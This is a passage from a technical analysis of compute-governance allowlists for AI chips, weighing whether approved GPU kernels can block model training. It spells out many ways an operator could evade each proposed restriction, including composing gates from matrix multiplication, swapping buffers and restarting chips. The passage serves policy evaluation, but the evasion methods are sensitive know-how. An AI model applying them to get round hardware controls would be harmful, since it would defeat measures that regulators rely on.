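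They also found that the question is decidable if each command performs only one basic operation, such as adding a right or creating a file. A command that creates a file then can't also give anyone rights over it, so nothing distinguishes one new file from another. This limits how many sequences the algorithm has to examine. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects the proof of how hard this restricted problem is. The original proof wrongly treated such systems as if rights only accumulate.

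The restriction is too severe for ordinary use, because even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. It also doesn't carry over to GPUs. One-operation commands are predictable because the access rights they write are fixed in advance, whereas a kernel calculates what it writes from the contents of memory. Even a kernel that performs a single multiplication is universal. Still, the comparison suggests that whether an authority can predict a system's behaviour depends on the rules for combining its parts, and that rules simple enough for prediction may exclude everyday tasks.

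### Useful lists that are not universal

Ordinary neural network training meets all four conditions. It multiplies weights by data, feeds the updated weights into the next step, uses data the developer has chosen, and repeats this many times. Running any finished model the operator supplies also meets them, because the operator provides both the weights and the inputs. An allowlist for either purpose is universal unless something other than the kernels restricts the operator.

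The lists that fall short, or come close, approve finished computations and not tools for building new ones:

| What the authority approves | What users can do | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Integer linear maps with fixed constants, and copies of complete numbers only | Filter signals and images | Floating-point arithmetic, thresholds, power spectra and their own filters |
| A complete sealed model that returns a short answer after one pass | Screen medical scans or sort images | Fine-tuning, other models and access to intermediate values |
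| A complete sealed language model | Chat, summarise text and write code | Fine-tuning, other models and their own changes to how the model runs |
| A fixed simulation in which only the starting data varies | Repeat one kind of forecast or engineering test | Changes to the equations, the resolution or the method |

Only the first of these is computationally weak on its own, and it stops being weak if the host supplies the nonlinear steps. The classifier and the language model can act as parts of a universal computer when the host connects one run to the next, but each gate or symbol then takes an enormous amount of computation. Simulations need individual review because some of them are interpreters. The Game of Life, for example, is Turing-complete, so approving a kernel that runs it on any starting grid approves every program that fits on the grid.

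Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a framework with a limited set of functions would require developers to change how they work. A hospital that runs one diagnostic model, or a company that serves one chatbot, might hardly notice. But a research laboratory could not do its job under any of the four lists, because it would need a new approval every time it changed a model.

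## What composed computation costs

Nearly every allowlist that an AI developer would accept is universal, so universality doesn't help an authority choose between lists. Lists do differ in how fast the operator can run forbidden work with them. A ban has failed if the banned program takes a day on approved kernels instead of an hour, but it has worked if the program takes a thousand years.

### The slowdown factor

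The slowdown factor S is the time a composed program takes divided by the time the best native program takes on the same chip. A native program is one whose kernels a developer wrote for the task. An operator limited to approved kernels with N chips can do as much forbidden work as an unrestricted operator with N/S chips. For example, 100,000 chips do the work of 50,000 if S = 2, and of a tenth of one chip if S = 1,000,000.

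If composition slows a computation too much, the operator would do better to use the CPU. Nvidia claims that four H100s run Smith-Waterman, an algorithm for comparing DNA sequences, 40 times as fast as a server with two 32-core CPUs. That is ten times per GPU, so a composed version with a slowdown above ten would run slower on one H100 than the original does on the CPU server.

The slowdown depends mostly on how far a task is from the approved kernels. Let f be the share of the native program's running time that goes to operations missing from the list, and suppose the composed versions of those operations take s times as long. If everything else runs at native speed, then

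S = (1 − f) + f·s.

If 5% of the work is missing and runs ten times slower, S is 1.45. If all of it is missing, S equals s.

The matrix-multiplication kernel can count routes in a transport network on its own. Smith-Waterman fits the approved kernels less closely. It fills a table in which each cell is the largest of a few sums, and the operator can compute the larger of x and y with approved kernels as x + ReLU(y − x). But a composed version can't use the H100's dedicated instructions for this kind of step, which Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) found made a computational biology algorithm at least 4.75 times faster in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis*. Ciphers, hash functions and most ordinary software fit even less closely, because they consist largely of operations on whole numbers and individual bits.

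### Adding 32-bit numbers with NAND gates

As an extreme case, suppose the operator builds the addition of two 32-bit integers, which ordinary programs do constantly, from NANDs.

Nvidia's specifications credit the H100 with 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers (int8). That figure assumes a feature that doubles the speed by skipping zeros in specially prepared matrices. Without it, the rate is about 1.98×10^15. The NAND from a matrix multiplication, 1·1 + a·(−b), takes two multiplications and two additions, or four operations. An adder needs nine NANDs per bit, so 32 bits take 288. The chip can therefore do at most

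1.98×10^15 / (4 × 288) ≈ 1.7×10^12

additions per second this way.

The chip can also add integers directly. Nvidia's H100 whitepaper gives a preliminary peak of 30 trillion 32-bit integer operations per second. Nvidia's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide* lists 128 integer additions per clock cycle for each multiprocessor, one of the H100's 132 processing blocks. At 1.755 GHz, the top clock rate of the H800 that Luo and colleagues tested, this also gives about 30 trillion per second. But the whitepaper lists only 64 integer cores per multiprocessor, which would halve the rate if each core does one addition per cycle. The slowdown is therefore about 17-fold, or about 9-fold at the lower rate.

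If arithmetic were the only limit, an allowlist of AI kernels would barely slow down a program made of logic gates. The guide lists 64 logical operations on 32-bit words per cycle for each multiprocessor, or about 4.7×10^14 single-bit operations per second for the whole chip. The matrix hardware can do 4.95×10^14 NANDs per second.

### Why real rates are far lower

The matrix hardware reaches peak speed only when it reuses the numbers it has read. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations on 34 million input numbers, or 4,096 operations per number. A NAND does four operations on four numbers, so the chip spends most of its time moving data.

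Even at one byte per number, a NAND reads four bytes and writes one. The H100 can move 3.35 terabytes per second to and from its main memory, enough for 670 billion NANDs or 2.3 billion 32-bit additions. This rate is less than a 700th of the arithmetic limit. Reaching it would also require a kernel that multiplies many tiny matrices in one launch.

A native kernel that reads two 32-bit numbers from memory and writes back their sum moves 12 bytes per addition, while the NAND version moves 1,440, so the NAND version is 120 times slower. Most native programs are faster than that kernel because they keep intermediate results in registers, the small, fast storage beside the arithmetic units. Composed programs can't do this across launches, because each kernel has to leave its output in memory for the next one. Compared with the peak of 30 trillion additions per second in registers, the NAND version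 is about 13,000 times slower. A single server CPU core can also do a few billion additions per second, so the operator would be using a whole H100 to do the work of one CPU core.

Waiting for data causes a separate delay. On the H800, Luo and colleagues measured 33 clock cycles to read from the nearest cache, 265 to 502 from the larger shared cache, and 656 from main memory. The longest chain of dependent NANDs in the 32-bit adder has 68 NANDs. If each one waits for main memory, one addition takes about 45,000 cycles, or 25 microseconds. Running a million additions in parallel hides this delay, but that isn't possible when each step of a program needs the previous result.

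Launches take time too. Suppose each takes five microseconds. In that time the H100 could do about 10 billion int8 operations, so an operator who computes one NAND per launch wastes nearly all of the chip's capacity and gets about 700 additions per second.

These figures are for NANDs, and a better method narrows the gap. The operator can store each 32-bit number as two 16-bit halves in 32-bit floating point, add the halves with a matrix multiplication, and compute each carry from the difference of two ReLUs, as in the 8-bit adder. This takes five multiplications and two ReLU launches for a batch of any size. It moves 228 bytes per addition, about a sixth as much as the NAND version.

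| Method on one H100 | 32-bit additions per second | Slowdown against native additions in registers | Slowdown against native additions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NANDs, counting arithmetic only | 1.7 trillion | 17 | not comparable |
| 16-bit halves and ReLU, with memory traffic | 15 billion | 2,000 | 19 |
| NANDs, with memory traffic | 2.3 billion | 13,000 | 120 |
| One NAND per launch | 700 | 43 billion | 400 million |

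These figures are calculated from published peak rates, not measured. A program that keeps small batches in the shared cache could do better than the two middle rows show, though smaller batches mean more launches. Interpreters made of neural-network layers are much slower still. Loom, for example, runs around 100 instructions per second.

### Training with inference kernels

Training a neural network and running one (inference) both consist mostly of matrix multiplications. A linear layer computes y = Wx, where x is a column of inputs and W is a matrix of weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures the network's error. This requires the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight.

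Let δ be the column whose entry δ_i is the rate at which the loss changes with the output y_i. Raising the weight w_ij by a small amount raises y_i by x_j times that amount and doesn't change the other outputs, so the loss changes with w_ij at the rate δ_i·x_j. These rates form the gradient, which is the outer product δxᵀ, itself a matrix multiplication of the column δ by the row xᵀ. For a batch of inputs, let X and Δ be the matrices whose columns are the x and δ for each input. The gradient is then ΔXᵀ.

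The simplest training method, plain gradient descent, subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient from the weights:

W ← W − ηΔXᵀ

The standard matrix-multiplication routine, usually called GEMM, does more than multiply. It computes

C ← αAB + βC,

where α and β are numbers the caller chooses. For inference, the host sets A = W, B = X, α = 1 and β = 0, and C receives the layer's output. If the host instead sets A = Δ, B = Xᵀ, α = −η and β = 1, and passes the address of the weights as C, the same kernel performs a gradient step.

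For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), let x be (1, 2), and suppose the correct output is (4, 3). The layer returns (5, 2). If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, δ is the output minus the correct output, (1, −1). The outer product of δ and x has the rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2). With η = 0.1, the launch changes the rows of W to (0.9, 1.8) and (0.1, 1.2). The layer now returns (4.5, 2.5), which halves both errors.

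An allowlist for inference will probably contain GEMM, the matrix-multiplication routine in cuBLAS. Nvidia (2022) describes the H100's matrix hardware as multiply-accumulate circuits and markets it for both training and inference. Nvidia's *Compute Capabilities* strongly recommends using that hardware through libraries such as cuBLAS.

A complete training run needs other operations as well, but most have a counterpart in inference:

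| Step in training | Mathematics | Where inference uses similar operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the error back through a linear layer | WᵀΔ | Matrix multiplication |
| Pass the error back through ReLU | Keep δ where the input was positive, otherwise 0 | Comparisons, and the entry-by-entry products in many language models |
| Find the error at the output of a language model | Softmax of the scores, minus 1 for the correct word | Softmax and addition |
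| Shrink the weights slightly at each update (weight decay) | W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηΔXᵀ | GEMM with β slightly below 1 |
| Update with Adam, a popular training method | Running averages of the gradient and its square, then a division by a square root | Normalisation layers, which use squares, roots and division |
| Combine gradients from several chips | Add the arrays and give every chip the total | Models split across chips, which also add partial results |

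The last step may not need a kernel, because the switches that connect H100s can add data as it passes through the network, according to Nvidia's 2022 description. Training also has to store each layer's input until the error comes back to that layer, which takes a lot of memory but no new code.

The work of training a linear layer consists of three matrix multiplications of equal size: WX in the forward pass, and WᵀΔ and ΔXᵀ in the backward pass. All three run at native speed if the inference allowlist includes GEMM. Only steps whose optimised kernels are missing from the list run slower, such as the backward pass through attention if its fused kernel is missing. If those steps take 5% of a native run and composing them makes them ten times slower, S is 1.45, as calculated earlier. The true value depends on the list and the model, but it is probably closer to 1 than to 10.

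Approving a multiplication kernel that doesn't accumulate would change little, because language models also add whole arrays, and the same addition kernel can apply the update. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix in 16-bit numbers and a batch of 8,192 words, the three multiplications take about 830 microseconds at peak speed. The separate addition reads two arrays and writes one, which adds about 30 microseconds, or less than 4%.

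### What the costs mean for each goal

An allowlist of AI kernels can work well for keeping unrelated code, such as password crackers or cryptocurrency miners, off AI chips, even though the kernels can be composed into any computation. These programs operate mainly on bits and integers and keep their intermediate results in registers, so their slowdown should be closer to 13,000 times than 17 times, and the operator would be better off running them on the CPU. The allowlist doesn't deter unrelated work that is mostly matrix arithmetic, including many physics simulations, in this way.

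The allowlist does little to prevent training while allowing inference. Its kernels already do most of the training work at full speed, and the only obstacle is the host software. An authority could choose kernels that favour inference, for example by approving only int8 multiplication, since many trained models run well in int8 while training usually needs more precision. But the operator can split each 16-bit number into two 8-bit halves and replace each 16-bit product with four 8-bit ones. The H100 does int8 operations twice as fast as 16-bit floating-point ones, so this takes roughly twice as long, plus the time to recombine the pieces.

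The third goal is to cap the total number of operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes halting training runs above a compute threshold, and mentions 10^25 floating-point operations as a figure that regulatory proposals often use. An allowlist doesn't count operations, so it can't enforce such a cap, and an operator who trains with GEMM would pass the threshold about as quickly as anyone else. If the device also has a reliable operation counter, composition hurts the operator, because wasted operations count toward the cap. The counter would have to include integer operations, though. Otherwise the operator could move the run to int8 kernels, which would run about half as fast but add almost nothing to the floating-point count.

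### How much slowdown an operator would accept

One could argue that slowdown is protection enough, since nobody would run a large project on chips that work at a fraction of their speed. There is some evidence for this among developers who have a choice. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of chips stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches. Nvidia puts the H100 at 3.2 times the speed of its predecessor, the A100, in the same 16-bit format, so being a few times slower is apparently enough, in time, to push a chip out of leading projects. Petrie and Aarne also guess that developers would see an extra cost of 1 to 2% as significant in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required the scheme, and 20% if their leaders strongly supported it.

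These figures describe developers who can buy better chips or who bear the costs of complying. An operator who is barred from training has no faster legal option, so it compares the slow run with no run at all. It will accept any slowdown that lets it finish in time. Suppose it has N chips and can wait for a time T, and the job would take D of chip time natively. The allowlist stops the job only if

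S > N·T / D.

At the H100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers, 10^25 operations take about 320 chip-years. An operator with 1,000 chips can therefore finish within a year if the slowdown is at most about 3, and one with 100,000 chips can do so if it is at most about 310. Real runs fall short of peak speed and so need more chip-years, which lowers both limits, perhaps by half or more. Even then, a slowdown of 100 would probably not stop the larger operator, and training on inference kernels has a slowdown of perhaps 1.5.

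The price of electricity wouldn't deter it either. At up to 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s would use at most about 610 gigawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $37 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. The chips cost billions. The larger cost is the other work those chips could have done. Losing that work would matter a lot to a company with paying customers, but it might not to a state that wants one particular model.

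An authority that relies on slowdown also needs a wide margin, because the terms of the inequality tend to change in the operator's favor. N grows as the operator buys chips. D shrinks as researchers find more efficient training methods, which is why Al Ramiah and colleagues want experts to revise compute thresholds regularly. S falls whenever someone finds a better way to compose the kernels. For example, replacing NANDs with 16-bit halves cut the slowdown for additions from memory from 120 to 19, using only operations already on the list.

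## Restricting the data and parameters a kernel may take

An authority that doesn't want to rely on slowdown can restrict what the host passes to approved kernels. Each restriction takes away something the composed programs need, but also makes the chip less useful for honest work.

### Computational power as a privilege

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, provides a general argument for such limits. It treats the inputs a program accepts as a formal language, with a grammar that defines which inputs are valid. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011) that an attacker programs a weird machine through its inputs, so a format that takes a powerful machine to process gives that power to the attacker. They recommend granting inputs no more computational power than the task requires, just as an administrator grants users no more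 access than their jobs require. For example, if messages never need to contain other messages, the format shouldn't allow nesting, so that a program with a small, fixed memory can check every message.

In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues reviewed 47 reported vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and estimated that 35 would not have occurred if its developers had followed LangSec's rules. Most of the other 12 involved the cryptography itself or threads interfering with one another. The estimate is suggestive evidence for the approach at best, because it comes from supporters of the approach reading bug reports.

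This approach works well for the arguments of a kernel launch, which are a short list of numbers and addresses that a device can check one by one. Buffers are harder to restrict because any array of numbers is a valid matrix, so a grammar would accept even an array that encodes the rules of a Turing machine.

Momot and colleagues treat this as a related but distinct problem, in which the input's format is simple but its meaning has too much power. One of their examples is Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose contracts are programs in a Turing-complete language. Ethereum charges a fee called gas for every operation, but this didn't prevent a large theft in 2016 from an investment fund built on such a contract. Gas limits how much a program can do but doesn't restrict what it does. An operation counter on an AI chip would have the same limitation.

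LangSec's *The Tower of Babel* calls the approach "the only path" to trustworthy software that takes untrusted inputs, but critics think it covers less than that. Erik Poll, a computer scientist at Radboud University Nijmegen, presents LangSec's remedies as answers to programs that mishandle input themselves. He treats it as a separate problem when a program forwards input to another component, such as a database, which then does something harmful with it. Sassaman and colleagues think a strict grammar can also stop attacks on databases, but they concede that a correct input checker doesn't make a system unexploitable.

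Poll's objection matters for allowlists because composing kernels means forwarding each launch's output to the next. Every launch in the 8-bit adder receives valid input and processes it correctly, and the launches form an adder only because of this forwarding.

### Bounds on indices and sizes

The mildest restriction is to reject values outside a set range. A bounds check on lookups would stop the attack on the approved rule table. It would break no correct software and add only one comparison per lookup, but it would not affect the adder or a well-formed Turing machine.

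An authority could also set a maximum matrix size, hoping to rule out large models. But the operator can split a large multiplication into smaller ones. If A consists of a left half A1 and a right half A2, and B of an upper half B1 and a lower half B2, then

AB = A1·B1 + A2·B2.

Developers already split matrices like this to spread a model over several chips, so a maximum size would cost the operator little.

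A minimum size is more effective against programs made of logic gates. If every matrix must have at least 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, the operator can stack 1,024 rows of the form (1, a) and 1,024 columns of the form (1, −b), and fill the rest with zeros. The launch then performs about 2.1 billion operations for 1,024 useful NANDs, or about 2 million per NAND instead of four. The operator could waste less computation by using ReLU and packing about 60 of the 8-bit adder's 17-number columns into each column of 1,024, but the multiplications would still do about 60 times more arithmetic than necessary.

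Training uses large matrices, so a minimum matrix size wouldn't slow it down. The minimum would inconvenience users with small models or short inputs, who would have to pad their matrices with zeros. Size limits therefore don't help an authority that wants to allow inference and forbid training, though they can help keep password crackers off AI chips.

### Fixed shapes and scalar arguments

A stricter rule fixes the sizes and other numbers that the host passes to a kernel. For the standard matrix-multiplication routine, C ← αAB + βC, an inference list could require α = 1 and β = 0. The operator could then no longer update weights with a single launch, because the update needs α = −η and β = 1.

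Both have substitutes. A separate addition kernel can apply the update, and the operator can put the factor −η into the data by multiplying the error at the network's output by it. The backward pass is linear in that error, so every gradient also comes out multiplied by −η.

Fixing the matrix shapes doesn't do much to stop the operator either. Suppose the list allows only one multiplication, of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 512 matrix, which is the shape for running one layer on 512 words. Passing the errors back through the layer uses the same shape. The gradient ΔXᵀ doesn't fit if the operator uses only 512 words, because Δ is then a 4,096 × 512 matrix. But the operator can collect the errors Δ and inputs X for eight groups of 512 words, so that Δ and Xᵀ are both 4,096 × 4,096, and then cut Xᵀ into eight pieces of 512 columns. Eight launches of the approved kernel, at about 17 billion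 operations each, then compute the gradient with the same amount of arithmetic as a single launch with the ideal shape. The operator only has to rearrange the data and use some extra memory.

Non-square layers make little difference. In a typical language model, one layer widens each token's vector and the next narrows it again, so the allowlist has to contain both shapes, and the backward pass through one layer can use the shape of the other.

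The rule would burden honest users more. Texts vary in length, so a company serving a chatbot would have to pad its inputs or get approval for several lengths. Anyone who wanted a model with a different width would need new approvals.

### Separating weights from activations

In a neural network's forward pass, the weights stay the same while the activations, the values the network calculates from each input, change. A device could label every buffer as either weights or activations. The multiplication kernel would accept only a weight buffer for A and activation buffers for B and C, and no kernel could write to a weight buffer. The host would load the weights through a separate command.

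This stops the operator from multiplying two results that the chip has just calculated. Building NAND as 1 − ab requires such a multiplication whenever both a and b come from earlier gates. It also blocks the usual gradient step, because Δ and X are both activations and the result has to go into the weights. If the lookup kernel can read only from weight buffers, the six-launch Turing machine loses three launches: the lookup in the tape and the two lookups in rows that earlier launches fetched.

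The operator could get around the labels by copying data to the host and back. To compute ΔXᵀ, it would copy Δ out of the chip and load it back as weights, and do the same with the updated weights. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer in 16-bit numbers and a batch of 8,192 words, these copies total about 200 megabytes. At 128 gigabytes per second they take about 1.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.83 milliseconds for the layer's three multiplications at peak speed. Training would take roughly two to three times as long.

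A limit on how often the host may load weights would block this method. A chip that serves one model loads it once and may keep it for weeks, while a training run updates its weights thousands of times or more. The limit would inconvenience cloud companies that switch between customers' models all day.

Attention creates the more serious weakness. Its queries and keys are both activations, so an allowlist for language models needs some kernel that multiplies activations by activations. If the allowlist includes that multiplication as a separate kernel, the operator can label everything as activations, including the weights of the model it is training, and the rule no longer restricts anything.

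The authority could instead approve only a fused attention kernel, which multiplies the queries by the keys, applies softmax and averages the values in one launch. This is a real improvement because the operator never sees the plain product, but the fused kernel is still functionally complete. Suppose one query is compared with two keys and, for bits a and b, the operator chooses inputs so that the scores are 100·(a + b − 1.5) and 0, with values 0 and 1. If a and b are both 1, the scores are 50 and 0, almost all the weight goes to the first value, and the output is almost exactly 0. Otherwise the first score is −50 or lower and the output is almost exactly 1, so the kernel again computes NAND. Training through such a kernel would be much more awkward than with a plain multiplication, though an operator might recover approximate products by keeping the scores small, where softmax is nearly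 linear.

Labels would do more for image classifiers and other networks without attention. They would also break some legitimate programs, such as recommendation systems that adjust their weights as new data comes in.

### Sealed weights

With sealed weights, the device also hashes each weight buffer when the host loads it and rejects any weights the authority hasn't approved. One check per load is enough if nothing can write to the buffer afterwards, so sealing depends on the labels.

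Sealing has a clear effect on matrix multiplication. Suppose the operator puts the bits a and b and the constant 1 into B, and the weights in A are fixed. Each output has the form

w1·a + w2·b + w3,

where the operator can't change w1, w2 and w3. Sums of this kind can't compute AND or NAND, for the same reason that additions and Fourier transforms can't, and feeding the output into more sealed multiplications only produces other sums of the same kind. The nonlinearity has to come from another approved kernel, such as ReLU.

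This holds only if the authority also fixes α. Suppose the operator can choose α, β and the sizes, and finds a weight w that isn't zero. It multiplies that single weight by b, with α = −a/w and β = 1, and with 1 already stored in C. The result is

(−a/w)·w·b + 1 = 1 − ab,

apart from a small rounding error. The host has to read a before each launch, so this is a slow way to build gates. But α can multiply a whole array at once, which lets a single bit switch millions of numbers on or off. Sealing the weights while leaving the scalar arguments open would therefore bring back the multiplication of data by data that sealing is meant to remove.

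With α fixed, the operator can still combine a sealed layer with ReLU and use a suitable neuron as a NOR gate, but the gates are slow. If each of the 512 columns of B carries one gate, a launch performs 17 billion operations to compute 512 gates. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, that allows about 30 million gates per second, or around 100,000 32-bit additions per second, far fewer than a single CPU core can do. The operator would do better to look for an approved kernel that multiplies activations by activations. If there is one, sealing the weights has little effect on training, since the new model's weights never have to enter a sealed buffer.

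Sealed weights rule out ordinary training, fine-tuning and unapproved models. They also rule out small changes that developers consider routine, such as converting a model to 8-bit numbers or adding an adapter (a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for one customer). The authority could approve such variants individually, but it would then have to decide how far a variant can differ from the original before it needs a new review.

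Many users could accept these restrictions. A cloud company that serves a few popular models needs new approvals only when it adds a model, and its customers can still adapt the models' behaviour through prompts. Petrie and colleagues expect that under their scheme, the users applying for a general-computing licence would mainly be those who want to develop models. That group would include universities, start-ups that train their own models and companies that fine-tune on private data.

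### Approving kernel, weights and arguments together

The restrictions so far check each part of a launch separately, so the operator can still combine approved parts in ways that no reviewer considered. It could apply one model's weights with a kernel that the authority approved for another, for example. An authority can prevent this by approving complete launches as bundles. An entry for one layer of a language model might look like this:

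| Part of the launch | What the approval fixes | What the operator can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Its hash | Run its own code |
| Buffer A | The hash of this layer's weights | Load other weights, or present data as weights |
| Buffer B | An activation buffer of 4,096 × 512 numbers | Pick out a single weight or a small part of the layer |
| Buffer C | A separate activation buffer | Overwrite the weights |
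| α and β | 1 and 0 | Pass a bit through α, or add to earlier results |

A large model would need hundreds of these entries for each input length. The developer's software could generate the list from the model, and the authority could run the same software and check that the lists match.

No entry restricts the numbers in B or when the host issues the launch. An operator who can launch a single layer with inputs of its choice can still use it to compute NOR gates, and an entry for attention still accepts any activations. Closing these gaps requires a rule that B must contain the output of a particular earlier launch, which limits the order of launches.

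The always-allowed workloads that Petrie and colleagues propose amount to bundles of this kind, since the authorities sign one model together with its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues leave open who should be able to sign. If each state could sign workloads for its own chips, it could exempt itself from an international agreement by approving whatever it wanted to run.

They also describe a way to avoid permanent approvals. An operator could voluntarily bind its chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, with no way to cancel, and the chips could prove this to others. For example, a company that serves one model could bind its chips to that model's bundle for six months, then switch to the next version. If someone discovers a danger in the model, the approval expires on its own at the end of the period.

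Another version would put the approval in the licence, as Petrie suggested for future work in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. In his basic design, each licence-checking block generates a random number, and the authority signs a licence for that number. The licence adds to the block's allowance. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation and stops when it reaches zero. Each block controls a simple piece of circuitry, such as some of the chip's addition logic or a switch that routes data, so it can't tell which model the chip is running. A licence for particular weights would need another component that hashes the weights and passes the result to the blocks.

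Sealing a whole model also doesn't stop the host from feeding the output of one run into the next, as in the circuit built from an image classifier. Petrie and colleagues discuss a related trick, in which a developer evades a size limit by passing one network's output to another as though a person had typed it. They suggest the device could require an authenticated connection to an individual human user. This would make it harder to use a sealed chatbot as a computer, but would also block many ordinary uses, since businesses often have software call models automatically.

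### Checking arguments at launch

All these rules need a device that checks every launch without delaying it. The best evidence that this is feasible is Picker, a system built for another purpose and presented in *Accurate and Ultra-Fast Launch-Time Validation of Idempotency for GPU Kernels* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Picker predicts from a launch's arguments whether the launch is idempotent, meaning that repeating it, even after an interruption, gives the same result. Software that knows in advance that a launch is idempotent can recover from a hardware fault by repeating it, without first saving a copy of the data.

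Whether a launch is idempotent often depends on its arguments. A kernel that adds arrays B and C and writes the sum to A is safe to repeat if all three are separate. If the host passes the same address for A and C, the kernel overwrites one of its inputs, and a second run adds B again. Of the 547 kernels that Han and colleagues studied, 490 could be safe or unsafe to repeat, depending on what the host passed.

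Picker works in four steps:

1. Before the kernel is ever launched, Picker analyses its machine code with the arguments as unknowns, and derives a formula for every memory address that the kernel reads or writes.
2. It compiles the formulas into a small checking function for that kernel.
3. When the host launches the kernel, Picker intercepts the command and runs the checking function on the actual arguments, which gives the ranges of memory that the launch will read and write.
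4. If no range that the launch reads overlaps one that it writes, Picker reports that the launch is safe to repeat. In any case of doubt, it reports that the launch is unsafe.

Suppose the adding kernel runs 2,048 threads that each write one 4-byte number, and A begins at address 100,000. The launch then writes to addresses 100,000 to 108,191. Picker can compute this range from the lowest and highest threads alone, because the address rises steadily with the thread number. This holds for 82% of the address formulas, and Picker can often rewrite the others into a similar form.

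Han and colleagues tested Picker on 18,217 launches from two sets of benchmark programs and four AI software packages. They recorded the actual memory accesses and found that 14,418 of the launches were safe to repeat. Picker identified all but 2,673 (18.5%) of these, and it never labelled an unsafe launch as safe. Every check took less than 5 microseconds, and about 90% took less than 1 microsecond. The checks added less than 1% to the running time of AI models. Analysing all the kernels beforehand took a total of 36 hours of CPU time.

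A bundle's argument rules are simpler than Picker's, so these speeds suggest that a device could enforce them. Checking that α is 1, that the sizes match and that A points to an approved weight buffer takes a few comparisons and no analysis of the kernel. But Picker runs on the host's CPU, which the operator controls, so an authority would have to move the check into the guarantee processor or the chip. Han and colleagues didn't test that kind of processor.

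Picker's errors would also matter more under an allowlist. When Picker fails to recognise that a launch is safe to repeat, the software saves a copy of some data and continues, but a device that refused the launch would stop the program. Picker recognised only 803 of the 1,289 launches in one training step of a GPT-2 language model as safe to repeat, so a device that ran only those launches could not complete a step.

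Picker's analysis failed for 43 kernels, most of them matrix-multiplication kernels, because their code has too many possible paths, so Picker labels all their launches unsafe. Honeycomb, the validator for AMD chips, did check the arguments of matrix multiplications, but for the simpler property that a kernel stays within its permitted memory. An authority could also require developers to write kernels that such tools can analyse, though these kernels would run somewhat slower.

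The larger gap is between idempotency, the property Picker checks, and the properties an authority cares about. A rule based on idempotency would happen to block the simplest form of training, because a weight update that overwrites the old weights is unsafe to repeat, while the same kernel running a finished model is safe. But the operator could use some extra memory to write the new weights to a second buffer and swap the two addresses after each step, and the updates would then pass. Idempotency doesn't identify training because it depends only on which addresses a single launch reads and writes, not on what the numbers mean or how thousands of launches fit together.

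Picker also can't read GPU memory at launch, so it can't distinguish a matrix of weights from a matrix of gradients. This limitation was the largest source of its errors. In about two thirds of the launches it missed, the kernel calculated an address from a number stored in memory, as a lookup does.

Han and colleagues suggest extending Picker to several kernels by keeping a table of running and waiting launches, with the memory each will read and write, to detect conflicts between launches. An authority could keep the same kind of table for every launch and use it to work out which launch produced the data that another reads.

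## Restricting and recording the order of launches

A device that keeps a table of launches and the memory each one reads and writes can also apply rules to the whole sequence. For example, it could require a model's layers to run in order, or reject new weights once the chip has started work. Restrictions on data and arguments check one launch at a time, so the operator can still choose which launch comes next.

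### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out what a mechanism can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and kernel allowlists work this way. Such a monitor can base its decision on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or what it would have done with other data.

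Schneider proved that the monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- Each run keeps or breaks the policy on its own, whatever the program might do in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that follows can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three is called a safety property. It requires that some identifiable bad event never happen, such as "the chip loads weights with an unapproved hash" or "a job uses more than 10^25 operations".

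"The operator eventually hands over its logs" is not a safety property, because the operator could still do so later. Adding a 30-day deadline makes it one. But Schneider points out that monitors can't enforce every safety property, and a deadline is a good example, since stopping the chip doesn't prevent the deadline from passing. The device can only penalize an operator who misses it.

Policies about the flow of information fail the first condition. For example, an authority may want a model's weights to contain nothing learned from a forbidden data set. That depends on whether the weights would have been different if the data set had been different, which a single run can't show. A monitor can enforce a stricter policy, such as blocking every launch that reads the data set or anything computed from it, but this also blocks harmless runs, such as one that only counts the words in the data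 set.

The rule "no training" raises a similar difficulty, because the authority has to translate it into events that a device can recognise, such as a launch that writes to a weight buffer. If it defines those events narrowly, the operator can train without causing them, for instance by writing to a second buffer and swapping the addresses, but a broad definition blocks other work.

### A small automaton over launches

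Schneider describes monitors as automata. Each state of an automaton has a list of permitted steps and the states they lead to. If the program attempts a step that isn't on the current state's list, the monitor stops it. His first example is a two-state automaton that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file.

A useful rule for an AI chip also needs only two states. In the "loading" state, the host may copy weights to the chip. The first launch moves the chip to the "serving" state, in which the host can no longer load weights. Only a restart that clears the memory returns the chip to the loading state. This rule stops an operator who has copied results to the host from loading them back as weights.

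But the operator could restart the chip after every update. If a restart takes one minute, restarts add about a week to a training run with 10,000 updates, a delay many operators would accept. If the device enforces a minimum of one hour between restarts, the same run takes more than a year.

A longer automaton can make a whole model run as one unit. Take a model with two layers and sealed weights, and two buffers, P and Q:

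| State | Only permitted command | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Copy an input from the host into P | Input ready |
| Input ready | Launch layer 1, reading P and writing Q | Half done |
| Half done | Launch layer 2, reading Q and writing P | Answer ready |
| Answer ready | Copy P to the host | Empty |

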